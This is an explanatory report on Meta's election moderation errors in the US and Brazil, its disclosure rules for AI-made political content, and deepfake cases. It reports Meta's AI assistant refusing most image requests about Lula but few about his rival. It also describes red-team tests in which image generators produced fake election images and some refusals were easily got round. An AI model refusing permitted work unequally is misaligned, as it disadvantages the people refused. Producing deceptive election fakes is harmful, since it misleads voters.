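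Meta gave its first explanation just after 6 p.m. Andy Stone, its vice president of communications, apologised and wrote that accounts that "post, share or comment at very high frequencies" can trigger automated systems, and that No Kings had done so in the run-up to the protests. The coalition replied that it had posted "only a handful of times" in the previous 24 hours, according to *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* (Legum, 2026).

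On Sunday Stone gave a different account. He wrote that the company's security software had detected a "Claude tool" looking through profiles, hashtags and posts, and that its rate of activity rose about fourfold in bursts on the day of the protests. Claude is an AI model made by Anthropic, and people can connect it to other software to gather information.

The Sunday explanation replaced the Saturday one, since posting and reading are different activities. It is also harder to check, because anyone could count the coalition's posts but only Meta has the logs of what an account reads. It is still plausible. Software that reads many profiles in quick bursts looks like scraping, the bulk copying of users' data, which platforms try to block. A volunteer who used an AI assistant to follow a hashtag would probably use it most on the day of the protest. That would explain how an account that posted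 little could be flagged, though a fourfold rise may be large or trivial depending on the starting level.

Stone presented a first guess about the fault as fact, which made his second explanation harder to believe. The change does not prove that Meta was hiding something, because first guesses about faults are often wrong.

The coalition asked Meta to answer eight questions in public by 21 October. Among other things, it wanted to know whether the Trump administration, a political party or anyone else had contacted Meta about the account, and whether Meta had internal directives on protests or on criticism of Trump. It also asked which policies the account had supposedly broken, whether Meta would release the enforcement logs, and how far AI agents were involved in building or running the automated systems.

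The coalition also asked why the hashtag #NoKings had stopped showing content on Instagram's desktop site for part of that afternoon. If the coalition was right, something else had gone wrong that neither of Stone's explanations accounts for, because suspending one account should not empty a hashtag that many other people use. The coalition also passed on users' reports that Meta's apps were restricting posts about early voting, but nobody has measured how many posts were affected.

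### Two Democratic Senate campaigns

On the evening of Tuesday 27 October, ten days after the protests, Meta suspended "Latinos Con Angie", an Instagram account that Angie Nixon's campaign had created to reach Latino voters. Nixon, a Florida state representative, was the Democratic candidate for the US Senate. Her staff were posting from a get-out-the-vote rally in Osceola County, which has a large Puerto Rican community, when the account was suspended. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who had signed the lawmakers' letter, spoke at the rally.

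Instagram's notice said that the account "or activity on it" broke Meta's standards on account integrity, according to *Democratic candidate says Meta suspended campaign page during key rally* (Carbonaro, 2026). Nixon had 180 days to appeal, until 25 April 2027, almost six months after the election. The account was back by early the next morning, too late for the rally.

The notice did not identify an offending post. Software might flag a second account as an impersonator if it carries a candidate's name and posts rapidly from an event, but that is a guess. Nixon was trailing her Republican opponent, Ashley Moody, by a few points, and one night without a secondary account is unlikely to have changed the race much.

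A month earlier, Sherrod Brown, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Ohio, had suffered a loss that was probably more serious. Half of his campaign's Facebook ads stopped running without notice over the last weekend of September, and many were still off about 48 hours later, according to Brown (2026), in *A technical glitch on Facebook just cost us thousands and thousands*. Brown wrote that the ads brought in most of his online donations, and in-person early voting in Ohio was due to start on 6 October. He was asking supporters for money, so he had reason to stress the damage, but he did not allege bias. He called the problem a glitch and said his team was not entirely sure of the cause.

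### The Brazilian case

Much more is known about Brazil, because a court could order Meta to explain its actions. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva faced Senator Flávio Bolsonaro, son of former president Jair Bolsonaro, in a runoff on 25 October. Flávio Bolsonaro had led the first round by 47% to 45%.

Lula's campaign accused Meta of favouring his opponent, and its complaint grew to cover several problems. Meta had temporarily stopped the campaign's page from running political ads. Martins (2026), in *On Eve of Vote, Brazil’s Federal Prosecution Office Demands Answers from Meta*, reported that Meta's AI assistant refused to make images supporting Lula but made them for Flávio Bolsonaro. Williams (2026), in *Brazil, Meta fined 1.2 million*, reported the campaign's claim that it had been unable to pay to promote its Instagram posts for nearly 24 hours on 9 and 10 October, which Meta attributed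 to a global failure. The campaign also alleged that Meta had limited the sharing of some of Lula's posts. Meta's automatic translation had turned a comment calling Flávio Bolsonaro a future *presidiário* (prisoner) into one calling him a future president.

The case then moved quickly:

| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 10 October | Lula's campaign complains to the Superior Electoral Court, Brazil's highest electoral authority |
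| 14 October | Federal prosecutors open a separate inquiry into account takedowns |
| 15 October | The court orders Meta to treat the candidates equally or pay 500,000 reais (about $90,000) a day |
| 19 October | The court finds Meta's reply insufficient and gives it 24 hours to prove equal treatment |
| 20 October | Meta files a list of 17 measures |
| 21 October | Federal prosecutors file a civil suit against Meta |
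| 25 October | Lula wins the runoff with 51.8% of valid votes |
| 10 November | The court fines Meta 7.5 million reais (about $1.3 million) |

Savarese (2026), in *Meta tells Brazil's electoral court it treats Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro equally*, dates the complaint to 15 October, but the court issued its first order that day, so Wallace's earlier date is more likely. The order covered Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Meta's AI tools, according to El Imparcial's *Meta podría pagar multas de 500 mil reales diarios en Brasil* (2026). On 19 October the court warned that the daily fine would double to a million reais if Meta could not show that it had complied, as MercoPress' *Meta races the clock to prove to Brazil's electoral court* (2026) reported.

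The most practical of the 17 measures was a promise that a person would review, within two hours, any decision by Meta's software to block or limit either campaign's advertising account. Meta admitted to technical errors, including the deactivation of Lula's ads, but denied taking sides, according to Observador's *Brasil no eleições. Meta afirma que aplicou medidas exigidas pela Justiça Eleitoral* (2026).

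The electoral prosecutor's office told the court that Meta had not fully complied, in part because the company had not explained how its AI tool handled content about each candidate. It also argued that the errors varied by candidate, and that this undermined the claim that they were merely technical. Federal prosecutors called Meta's earlier answers generic and insufficient, and gave the company 48 hours to say whether it would follow their recommendations.

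After the vote, the electoral court unanimously fined Meta 7.5 million reais ($1.3 million) for obeying its orders late and incompletely, not for favouring a candidate. The fine was 500,000 reais a day for three days and a million a day for six. At its second-quarter rate, Meta takes in the total as revenue in about three minutes. According to Macia (2026), in *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir ordens*, the judges objected that Meta had substituted its own deadlines for the court's, filed reports in English and made statements too general to verify. They refused to raise the fine to 10 million reais.

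ABC News' *Brazil fines Facebook $1.3M for failing to comply with court orders* (2026) reports that Justice Marco Aurélio Bellizze wrote that a finding of deliberate interference would need "compelling evidence of intent", presented in full proceedings. The court had seen no such evidence so far, so the accusation of bias was unproven, but the court had not tried it either. The court also kept Meta's technical documents on its algorithms secret, so outsiders cannot examine the company's best evidence in its own defence. The federal prosecutors' civil suit is a separate case with no known ruling.

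### Which systems misfired

Wallace set the autumn's errors beside Meta's shift from human reviewers to language models. It is tempting to connect the two. The evidence doesn't yet support it:

| What went wrong | System that misfired, as far as anyone knows | Evidence that an LLM made the decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No Kings account suspended | Automated detection of unusual activity, which Meta later called network security | None; Meta said it had detected someone else's AI tool |
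| "Latinos Con Angie" suspended | Automation applying the account integrity rules | None |
| Brown's ads stopped | Unknown | None |
| Lula's ad accounts restricted | Enforcement of Meta's fraud policies | None |
| Promotion payments failed in Brazil | A global failure, according to Meta | None |
| Images of Lula refused | Meta's AI assistant | An AI product gave the refusals, but a separate filter may have caused them |
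| Comment mistranslated | Automatic translation | None |

Five days before the runoff, the Oversight Board (2026) said the fraud policies had caused the problems with Lula's ad accounts. Fraud checks and limits on unusual activity are older than LLMs, and both can work without understanding what an account posts. The No Kings page might even have stayed up if a language model had reviewed it first, since a current model could easily have recognised a well-known protest group on the day of its protest.

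An LLM may still have been involved in Florida, since Meta's notice contained so little detail. Meta's move to automation could also have done harm indirectly, if fewer people were on duty to notice and reverse mistakes. The Board said it was unclear why the company's election work had not led to a much quicker resolution for No Kings. Meta's plan for the midterms had promised an operations centre to monitor events in real time.

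### Error or bias

In his newsletter, *Popular Information*, Legum argued that Meta was biased. He described the No Kings case as the latest in a series of "errors" affecting critics of Trump or his associates. The series included the Lula case, in which Lula's opponent was Trump's preferred candidate. In September Instagram had disabled the accounts of Albanian groups protesting against a resort planned by Trump's son-in-law, Jared Kushner. Meta had also initially rejected ads for a critical documentary about Elon Musk. In each case the company said it had made a mistake.

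Legum also pointed to Meta's ties to Trump as a motive. Meta gave $1 million to Trump's second inauguration and $5 million to his White House ballroom, and paid $25 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over his suspension from Facebook. It also put Dana White, a Trump ally, on its board. When Legum asked whether the administration or its allies had been in touch about No Kings, a Meta spokesperson did not answer and sent him Stone's post about the Claude tool.

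This is a good reason to investigate, but the list of errors is weak evidence. Legum was looking for Trump critics, and when roughly one in every eleven to thirteen of Meta's removals was a mistake, a reporter could probably compile a similar list for almost any large movement. The list also lacks a figure for how often Meta wrongly restricted Trump's supporters over the same months. Motive is weak evidence too, because Meta wanted to please the president just as much on all the days when it did not restrict No Kings.

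Unlike the others, one of Legum's examples involved a government request. In October 2025 Meta took down a Facebook page that tracked immigration agents in Chicago after the Justice Department asked it to. Pam Bondi, the attorney general at the time, announced the request. Because Meta had removed political content at this administration's request, the coalition's question about contacts was fair. No similar request has come to light about 17 October.

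The evidence for technical error is better, though much of it comes from Meta. The company reversed the American suspensions within hours and apologised to No Kings the same day. The coalition's suspension lasted 90 minutes and put it in the national news, so it would have been ineffective as planned censorship. In Brazil, Meta said its technical problems had affected other countries too, according to Observador's *Eleições no Brasil. Meta multada por tratamento desigual de rivais* (2026). Público's *El Tribunal Electoral de Brasil da 24 horas a Meta* (2026) reported that both campaigns, not just Lula's, complained to the electoral court. However, Flávio Bolsonaro's team also had a tactical reason to claim unfair treatment once Lula's had done so.

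The most useful evidence comes from internal Meta messages obtained by the newspaper *Folha de S. Paulo*. In them, staff acknowledged that Lula's accounts had faced restrictions that Flávio Bolsonaro's had not. According to the paper's headline, engineers spoke of technical failures. People have less reason to keep to a public line when writing to colleagues, so the messages support both Meta's explanation that the cause was technical and the Lula campaign's complaint that the restrictions affected the two men unequally.

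The image requests are the clearest example of how an error can fall much more heavily on one side without anyone intending it. In data that Meta gave the court, its AI tool refused 98.1% of requests related to Lula and 24.7% of requests for images supporting Flávio Bolsonaro, so a request about Flávio Bolsonaro was about 40 times as likely to succeed. Some rule or filter must have treated the two men differently, perhaps because one was a sitting president or because someone had blocked one name and not the other. The two categories may not match exactly, but a difference in wording could not plausibly explain so large a gap, and random faults would not produce one. Bellizze accepted that Meta had taken steps to narrow the gap but found no proof that treatment had become identical.

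Error is the more likely explanation for the two American suspensions, though this is less certain for the one in Florida because so little is known about it. In Brazil, Meta's systems treated the candidates unequally, but it is unclear whether this was intentional. Meta says it applies "the same rules to every candidate", but the same rules can have unequal effects when the software enforcing them is faulty.

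Meta could help settle the argument by publishing how often it wrongly restricts candidates' accounts, broken down by party. The Oversight Board has wanted something similar since Brazil's 2022 election, when it called for a framework with public measures of how well Meta's election work performs. The Board said in October that Meta still cites totals, such as the number of accounts removed, and has no public metrics that show the gaps in its enforcement.

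### Faster appeals before a vote

The argument for giving political accounts a quicker route to a human reviewer is that a campaign cannot hold its rally again after election day, whereas a wrongly suspended shop can make up some of its lost sales later. A week before the midterms, McSherry (2026) addressed the problem in *Social Media When Elections Are Close*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. She conceded that perfect moderation, which would be "swift and swiftly appealable", is impossible at the scale of a large platform. But she argued that powerful companies must still try to get reasonably close, above all when access to good information can affect whether people take part in politics.

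The No Kings Coalition asked Meta to guarantee human review of every automated moderation decision related to the midterms within one hour, until the winners took their seats. In Brazil, Meta promised a two-hour limit, and only for the advertising accounts of two presidential campaigns.

The coalition's version is too broad to work as written, because Meta's software makes an enormous number of decisions and someone would first have to identify the ones that concerned the midterms. The Brazilian version would be easy to carry out but would have missed both American suspensions, because neither involved an advertising account. A version between the two looks feasible. The midterms filled about 470 seats in Congress, so there were fewer than a thousand main candidates, and a company of Meta's size could manage a list of their accounts even if each had several.

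Meta made the No Kings page visible again after 93 minutes, which would have met a two-hour limit, but its administrators couldn't get back in for another two hours and 38 minutes. A useful guarantee would have to cover the ability to post as well as the page's visibility.

The Oversight Board favoured preventing such mistakes. Meta's cross-check programme already lets it designate important civic accounts so that a person reviews a decision before it takes effect. The Board asked why the No Kings accounts were not on that list, and said that experts inside Meta should have handled the restrictions on Lula's ad accounts. The coalition wanted to know how Meta treats Trump and his allies under such lists compared with groups that encourage voting.

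Requiring review before action is risky because hackers do take over candidates' accounts. If one of them used a listed account to post a false polling date, the post would stay up until a reviewer got to it. Meta could limit the damage by hiding that post at once and leaving the rest of the account alone until a person had reviewed it. Under that approach, Nixon's campaign could also have kept posting from the rally while it disputed whatever had triggered Meta's action.

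## Rules for AI-made political content, tested on the campaign's deepfakes

Meta's rules on AI-made political content mostly require disclosure. A deepfake of a candidate can stay up, and a campaign can pay to promote it, unless it breaks another rule, such as the bans on false voting information and impersonation. Meta has separate rules for organic posts, which the lawmakers asked about in question 2, and ads, which they asked about in question 4.

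### The two sets of rules

The rules for ads are in Meta's *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics*. For organic posts, the main public source is the midterm plan Meta published in February.

| | Political ads | Organic posts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What people must disclose | Photorealistic images or video and realistic audio, if someone used another company's generative AI tools to show something untrue | Photorealistic video and realistic audio that someone digitally created or altered |
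| Still images | Included | Not included |
| What Meta looks for itself | Since 1 June 2026, signs that someone used another company's AI tools | C2PA records and other technical signals |
| Where the notice appears | For declared AI use, on the ad and in the Ad Library; for detected AI use, under "About this ad" in the three-dot menu | An "AI info" label, which also tells users whether Meta relied on a technical signal or the poster's own declaration |
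| Penalty for not disclosing | Meta rejects the ad and may penalise repeat offenders | Meta "may apply penalties" |
| Final week of the campaign | No new political ads | No special rule |

Advertisers must disclose AI material that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not, a realistic person who does not exist, or a realistic event that did not happen. They must also disclose altered footage of real events and fake recordings of events that allegedly took place. A campaign would have to disclose even AI-made stock footage of two strangers shaking hands if it looked real.

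Meta has narrowed the disclosure duty in another respect. Advertisers used to have to disclose realistic material that was "digitally created or altered". Meta changed this to "created or edited using third-party generative AI tools" in the revision that announced automatic detection. On a plain reading, an advertiser no longer has to disclose a clip that someone slowed down in ordinary editing software to make a candidate sound drunk. Meta's February plan still had the wider wording for organic posts, so an ordinary user who posted that clip would have to disclose it, while a campaign paying to promote it might not.

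The new wording also leaves out Meta's own AI tools. That may be harmless, since Meta can record what its tools produce and label it without asking the advertiser, but the disclosure rule does not require Meta to do so.

Few people will see the notice on a detected ad, because they have to open a menu to find it. In February, Meta said it would put the information on the ad itself when an advertiser declared AI use. If both arrangements still apply, an advertiser who doesn't declare AI use and is caught could get a less visible notice than one who does. Meta says it will reject an ad if the advertiser fails to make a required disclosure, which should prevent this. But it also says advertisers don't need to do anything when its software detects AI, and it has not explained how it decides which detected ads to label and which to reject.

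The block on new ads in the final week exempts any ad that at least one person has already seen. A campaign could show a deepfake ad once on the day before the block began and then run it until the polls closed. The block still gives the other side a week to find the ad and answer it.

### How a signed record works and how it gets lost

C2PA is named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the industry group that developed it. Suppose a campaign volunteer asks an AI image generator for a photo of a senator asleep at a hearing. If the generator supports C2PA, the process is roughly this:

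1. The generator writes a short record stating that AI made the picture.
2. It computes a hash of the picture, a string of characters that a formula derives from the file's data, and adds it to the record. Changing even one pixel would produce a completely different hash.
3. The company signs the record with a private key, a secret number that only it holds. It attaches the signed record to the file, along with a certificate that identifies the company and contains the matching public key.
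4. When the volunteer uploads the picture to Facebook, Meta's software uses the public key to check the signature and confirms that it trusts whoever issued the certificate. It then computes the hash again and compares it with the one in the record.

If everything matches, Meta knows that the company signed this file and that nobody has changed it since, so it can add the AI info label. Forging such a record is very hard without the private key. If someone edits the picture but leaves the old record attached, the hashes no longer match.

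Removing the record is much easier, because it is attached to the picture but isn't part of what people see. Many apps re-encode pictures to save space, which changes the pixels slightly, and they often don't copy the record to the new file. Even if an app does copy it, the old hash won't match the new file, so the app would have to sign a new record describing what it did. A screenshot or a photo of the screen is a new file with no connection to the original record. Someone running an AI model on their own computer can also avoid attaching a record at all.

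A valid record is therefore good evidence that a picture came from AI, but a missing record shows very little because most genuine photos also lack one. The method works best when people are not trying to hide their use of AI.

Invisible watermarks are harder to lose. The generator makes tiny changes across the whole picture, which a detector can recognise even after ordinary compression and often in a screenshot. Heavy editing can still destroy them, and a platform needs access to the right detector to find them. Google's Gemini still put an invisible watermark in its images in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026). Meta says it uses "a combination of industry standards and technology" but does not list the watermarks it can read.

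Labels of either kind help only if software checks for them. California now requires AI companies to put digital labels in the images their tools generate. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, tested chatbots after the law took effect. In *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*, the center's Ahmed (2026) wrote that most chatbots were not checking for these labels. A voter who asks a chatbot whether a picture is real may therefore get a wrong answer even when the file contains a label showing that AI generated it.

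### The Senate deepfakes in Texas and Georgia

The Talarico ad that the lawmakers described seems to be the video covered in The Slop's *Reality optional AI deepfakes swamp 2026 midterm campaign*. According to that little-known site, the fake Talarico stood in front of a Texas flag, read out the real Talarico's old social media posts and added admiring comments that the real one had never made. Hany Farid, who specialises in digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, called the result "hyper-realistic". The words "AI GENERATED" appeared in small, faint text in a bottom corner.

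The lawmakers did not name the ad's sponsor or cite an entry in Meta's Ad Library, which would have shown whether the video ran as a paid ad on Facebook or Instagram.

If the video did run there, the advertiser had to declare the use of AI to Meta, because the video showed a real person saying things he did not say. The text in the corner would not have been enough. Unlike a C2PA record, though, that text stays in the picture when someone copies or films the video, unless they crop it out.

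Meta's AI rules would have let the ad run once the sponsor made the declaration. Viewers might have learned that AI was involved, but without a Community Note or a fact-check, Meta would not have told them which words were Talarico's own.

About six months before the vote, a group called Citizens for Sanity posted six ads over several days that used AI-generated content to mock Talarico, PolitiFact reported. In one, a lifelike Talarico talks about reckoning with "my whiteness, my masculinity" while a woman hurries three children past him. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that his Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, later ran an ad in which an AI-generated Talarico wrote in a Bible with a crayon and gave an invented speech about God and gender. Talarico replied, "They are lying about a candidate in this race."

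These ads also show why a ban would be difficult to write. Many viewers will take the crayon as a joke, and political strategists quoted in The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* defended AI video as a tool for satire. The fake speech in the same ad is harder to defend as satire, because a viewer could reasonably think that Talarico had said something like it. A rule against attributing invented words to a real candidate without an obvious sign that they are invented would prohibit the speech but allow the crayon. Meta would still have to decide what counts as obvious, and faint text in a corner should not qualify.

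Meta already has some of the technology it would need to find such ads. It uses facial recognition to detect scam ads that misuse public figures' faces. Ordinary attack ads also show opponents' faces, so a match alone proves little. But if Meta flagged only ads that had both a match and signs of AI, reviewers would have a fairly short list to check.

The lawmakers mentioned "multiple confirmed deepfake incidents" across the Texas and Georgia Senate races but did not name the Georgia candidate or describe what the video showed. The Georgia case therefore adds almost nothing to the Texas example as evidence about Meta's safeguards.

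### "Emily Hart"

Emily Hart's case is better evidence about Meta, because her account was on Instagram. The medical student in India who invented her gained thousands of subscribers and millions of views, the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin wrote in the letter. Instagram had removed the account by the time *WIRED* published its story on 21 April 2026. The lawmakers did not say how long the account had been up or whether Meta had ever labelled its posts.

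Meta's rules for invented people depend on whether anyone pays to promote the content. An advertiser must disclose "a realistic-looking person that does not exist" in a political ad. For organic posts, Meta requires disclosure only of video and audio, so the student could have posted AI-generated photos of Emily Hart without disclosing them. Meta might still have labelled the photos if its software had found a C2PA record or another signal, but screenshotting each photo first would have removed the record.

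The impersonation rule doesn't cover this case either. Meta removes impostor accounts that people report, but the Emily Hart account wasn't impersonating a real person, so nobody could report being impersonated. Instagram eventually acted against the account for fraudulent activity, which had more to do with how it was run than with AI or politics.

The simplest improvement would be to extend the disclosure rule for organic posts to photorealistic images of people who do not exist, at least on accounts that post about politics. Dishonest users would ignore this requirement, as they can ignore the one for video, but it would give Meta grounds to act against an account like this one before the company had proof of fraud.

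### The fake news bulletin in Ireland

The Connolly video is the best documented of the four cases. An account called "RTÉ News AI", unconnected to the Irish public broadcaster RTÉ, posted it on Facebook no more than three days before the election of 24 October 2025. In the video, an AI version of the newsreader Sharon Ní Bheoláin announced that Connolly had withdrawn. A fake Connolly then confirmed it "with great regret", and a fake correspondent said that the election was cancelled and that Connolly's rival, Heather Humphreys, would win automatically.

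The Irish Times' *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025) reported that the video was up for almost 12 hours and had nearly 30,000 views and almost 200 shares. The Irish Post reported nearly 200,000 views, but that figure seems to cover all the fake account's videos. The account's earlier videos had stayed up for days. RTÉ reported that in one bulletin, a fake presenter announced early results in which 56% of the ballots were spoilt.

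Nobody has publicly identified the person behind the account, and it is unclear whether Meta had labelled the video. The account's name included "AI", but a viewer could easily have taken the account for an AI experiment by the real broadcaster.

Meta took the account down on the Wednesday. The Irish Times reports that it acted after the Irish Independent newspaper contacted it, while Irish Examiner's *'Malicious deepfake'* reports that it acted after Ireland's Electoral Commission raised concerns. Both accounts may be true, and in either case outsiders seem to have found the video before Meta dealt with it.

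Meta cited its ban on impersonating people and organisations to justify the removal. It could equally have cited its rule against misinformation that interferes with voting. Meta apparently didn't use its disclosure rule, which would have been a poor remedy because viewers would not have learned from an AI label on the bulletin that the election was still on.

The video probably did little harm, since Connolly led Humphreys by 38% to 20% in a poll the week before and went on to win. The twelve-hour delay is more worrying, because it would cover most of a polling day. Meta's software could have caught the video from its audio alone, without detecting that the face was AI-generated. A transcript would have included the claim that Friday's election was cancelled, which a current language model would easily identify as false.

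### What Meta did when Irish monitors reported AI content

The same election provided a wider test than the Connolly video, a single case that Meta could reasonably call an exception. EDMO Ireland, part of a European network that studies disinformation, reported content that seemed to break the platforms' own rules. It used a rapid response system that the platforms had agreed to take part in, though they did not have to act on the reports. O'Brien and Culloty (2026) published the results in *Are Tech Companies Meeting Obligations to Protect Elections?* in August, the same month as the American lawmakers' letter.

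EDMO Ireland reported 177 posts and accounts in about five weeks, and platforms acted on half of them. Instagram acted on 59% and Facebook on 44%, compared with 54% for TikTok and 48% for YouTube, so Meta looks about average.

The averages hide a large difference between kinds of content:

| What EDMO Ireland reported | Items | Items platforms acted on | Platforms that acted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
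| Illegal election-day content | 49 | 49 | Not broken down |
| AI-generated election content | 26 | Half | YouTube and TikTok only |
| Election disinformation | 85 | 13 | Instagram and TikTok only |
| Harassment and abuse | 13 | 9 | Not broken down |

The remaining four reports concerned incitement to violence and political advertising. Meta did not act on any of the AI-generated content that EDMO Ireland reported, and Facebook did not act on any of the disinformation. The roughly 24 items Facebook did act on must therefore have come from the other categories, where the law often left it little choice.

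The sample of AI content is small. YouTube and TikTok acted on about 13 of the 26 items, so at most about 13 could have been on Meta's platforms. EDMO Ireland also chose what to report, and Meta may have thought some of the items broke no rules. But the reports came from specialists, through an official channel, in the weeks around a national election. O'Brien and Culloty found that platforms usually dealt with reports within 24 hours but left many items up for days, and repeatedly could not explain inconsistencies in how they applied their rules.

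Meta had stronger legal reasons to act in Ireland than in the United States. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to reduce risks to elections, and Ireland's media regulator reminded Meta of this duty after the Connolly video. If Meta left reported AI content alone there, Americans have little reason to expect their reports would have worked better.

### How much AI-made material the campaign produced

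The lawmakers were right that AI-made candidates had become standard campaign material. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found 33 AI ads by May 2026. By early September it had found at least 164, with just under $80 million spent on them (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). By 11 October the totals were 220 ads and more than $137 million, according to Rogelberg. The group had found less than $50,000 of such spending in the 2024 campaigns.

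Campaigns spent a final total of $187 million on promoting the ads, not counting the cost of making them, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), which cites a report from Poynter. The average up to October was more than $600,000 an ad, which suggests that the count covers mostly well-funded ads and misses many cheap ones. The group calls its figures an undercount because it finds AI ads through news reports, disclaimers and its own monitoring.

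These totals are not limited to Meta's platforms and include harmless uses of AI as well as deepfakes, but they show that voluntary disclosure works poorly. Rogelberg reported that more than 70% of the ads carried no notice that they contained AI. The true share may be higher, because the researchers found AI ads partly by searching for disclaimers. The figure does not measure rule-breaking on Facebook, since an advertiser could have declared AI use to Meta without including a notice in the video. But when most sponsors choose not to tell viewers, Meta cannot safely rely on them to fill in its form.

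Republican campaigns and groups accounted for 81% of the ads and 88% of the spending in the October count. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the project, thinks this is because Republican voters were more favourable towards AI. If Meta enforced its disclosure rule strictly and fairly, most of the ads it rejected would probably be Republican, and it would face the same accusation of bias that Zuckerberg made against fact-checkers.

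False claims about the election itself are a separate problem and often don't involve AI. NewsGuard's *2026 Elections Misinformation Tracker*, which covers 12 platforms, had recorded 432 appearances of 32 false claims by 26 October, EconoTimes reported. Fourteen of the claims alleged election fraud. NewsGuard found them on more than 256 social media accounts and 64 websites, and in 24 segments on national cable news.

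X accounted for 57% of the appearances, and 17 of the claims started there. The other 11 platforms together had about 186 appearances, so Meta's apps were not the main source of the claims that NewsGuard tracked. But appearances don't measure audience, and one post on Facebook could reach more people than dozens on X. Researchers can also see less of what circulates in private groups and messages.

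### Meta's own image tools

Meta also makes tools that can produce deceptive political images. In the spring of 2026, the Brennan Center tested six image generators, including Meta AI, and every one produced convincing false election content. The results included images of a person stuffing a stack of mail ballots into a drop box and of a federal memo, on official-looking letterhead, reporting millions of ineligible voters.

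The researchers repeated the test in October. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, found real safety improvements only at OpenAI, whose ChatGPT now answered prompts about election fraud with cartoons. Meta AI had got worse on at least one prompt. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, reports that it produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, though it garbled some of the text.

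One prompt is weak evidence of a policy change, because image generators can respond differently to the same request on different days. The spring results matter more, since they show that all six tools could already do this. Some refusals were also easy to get around. Runway, a video and image generator, replaced the ballots in one requested scene with ordinary mail, and Gemini put the ballots back when the researchers asked.

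ChatGPT's cartoons suggest a simple solution that Meta could copy. A cartoon of ballot-stuffing can still make a political point, but nobody will mistake it for a photograph. The chatbots did much better with text than with images. None of the six that the Brennan Center tested endorsed false claims about elections, even under pressure, although their answers contained some factual mistakes. The companies had evidently trained them to handle such claims in text but had not taken the same care with images.

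Meta's rules also would not require someone who posted the memo or the executive order on Facebook to disclose that AI made it, because both are still images. An advertiser would not have to disclose this either if the image came from Meta AI, because the rule for ads covers only third-party tools. In both cases, the public would depend on Meta to detect and label the image.

The likeness tool that Meta withdrew in the summer of 2026 raised a similar problem. If it made deepfakes of users without their consent, as Mullin's press release claimed, a disclosure rule limited to other companies' tools would not have covered a political ad made with it. Withdrawing the tool stopped Meta from adding to such fakes, but people could still make them with other companies' tools.

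### Whether an AI label would change what voters believe

None of these counts and tests measured whether AI-made content changed anyone's vote. It is also unclear how much Meta's labels would help. The warning labels in Martel and Rand's experiments, which cut belief in false posts by more than a quarter, marked claims as disputed by fact-checkers. An AI info label shows only how someone made the file, so it can appear on a campaign's true claims and be absent from false ones that use real photographs.

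Ridout thinks false claims in an ad may influence people even when they know that AI made it. This is plausible, and a label does not prevent it. A voter who knows that Talarico never wrote in a Bible with a crayon may still come away thinking that he does not take religion seriously, which is presumably what Paxton wanted.

If Meta labels most AI videos but not all, people may start to assume that a video without a label is real, which would help anyone who had removed the C2PA record. Ridout also worried about the opposite reaction, in which voters decide, "I don't know what to believe anymore," and give up on facts. A more prominent label might make both problems worse.

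Labels are still worth having, because people have a right to know when a video of a candidate is artificial. But it is more useful to remove something like the Connolly video quickly, and to tell viewers of an invented speech that the candidate never gave it.

### Answers to questions 2 and 4

Meta's public documents answer most of question 4. Political advertisers must disclose realistic AI-generated sound and images that show something untrue, if they made them with another company's tools. The lawmakers asked about AI that "would mislead a user", but Meta's rule depends on whether the material looks or sounds real, so it covers some harmless footage and leaves out a misleading cartoon. Meta has not published how many ads it rejected for breaking the rule, so it is impossible to judge how well the rule works.

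Question 2 is only half answered. For the three kinds of organic content that the lawmakers named, the position is roughly this:

- **Deepfake videos of candidates:** the person posting must declare them. Meta removes them if they break another rule, for example by giving a false voting date.
- **Synthetic audio of officials:** the same applies, provided that it sounds realistic.
- **Impersonation accounts:** Meta bans them and removes those that people report.

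In its February plan, Meta says it enforces its voting rules on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It does not mention WhatsApp, which the lawmakers included in their question.

Meta has not published average removal times for any of its platforms. The Irish Post reported Meta's claim that it usually removes deepfakes within seconds, but the Connolly video stayed up for 12 hours and the other fake bulletins for days. The claim could still be true if Meta's software catches most fakes immediately and misses a few.

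In that case the lawmakers would learn very little from the average they asked for. If Meta removed 999 deepfakes after ten seconds each and one after 12 hours, the average would be 53 seconds, even though that one might have done nearly all the damage. The lawmakers would have done better to ask how many times people viewed deceptive deepfakes before Meta removed them, and how long the slowest removals took.

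## Fake accounts, paid influencers and Meta's election staff

A true post can still mislead voters who don't know who wrote it or paid for it. The lawmakers asked Meta about paid influencers (question 3), fake accounts (question 6) and anonymous Pages (question 7). They also asked how many people at Meta work on US elections (question 1) and whether election officials have a direct way to contact them (question 5).

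### A complaint from a California House race

State senator Aisha Wahab told KQED that finding fake accounts was Meta's job. She was running against Melissa Hernandez, a fellow Democrat, in the 18 August special election for the House seat that Eric Swalwell had given up. Shortly before the vote, Wahab described a surge of hostile comments from accounts that often had "one friend and three posts", none of them about the district. KQED's *Aisha Wahab to File FEC Complaint Over Alleged Election Interference* reports that some of the comments made false claims, such as that she had assaulted a former staff member.

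Her campaign prepared a request for Meta to analyse the accounts. It also planned to ask the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign-finance law, whether someone had paid for an organised effort without reporting it. Hernandez denied using bots and said they were attacking her campaign too.

Wahab won the special election (Austin, 2026, *California lawmaker Aisha Wahab wins special election to succeed Eric Swalwell*). On 3 November, she had more than 58% of the early count for the full term (KQED, *Wahab Well Ahead of Hernandez in East Bay Congressional Race*). She soon declared victory, though Hernandez had not yet conceded (Strzemp, 2026, *Wahab claims victory in CD 14 race*). The accounts therefore did not cost her the seat, whoever ran them.

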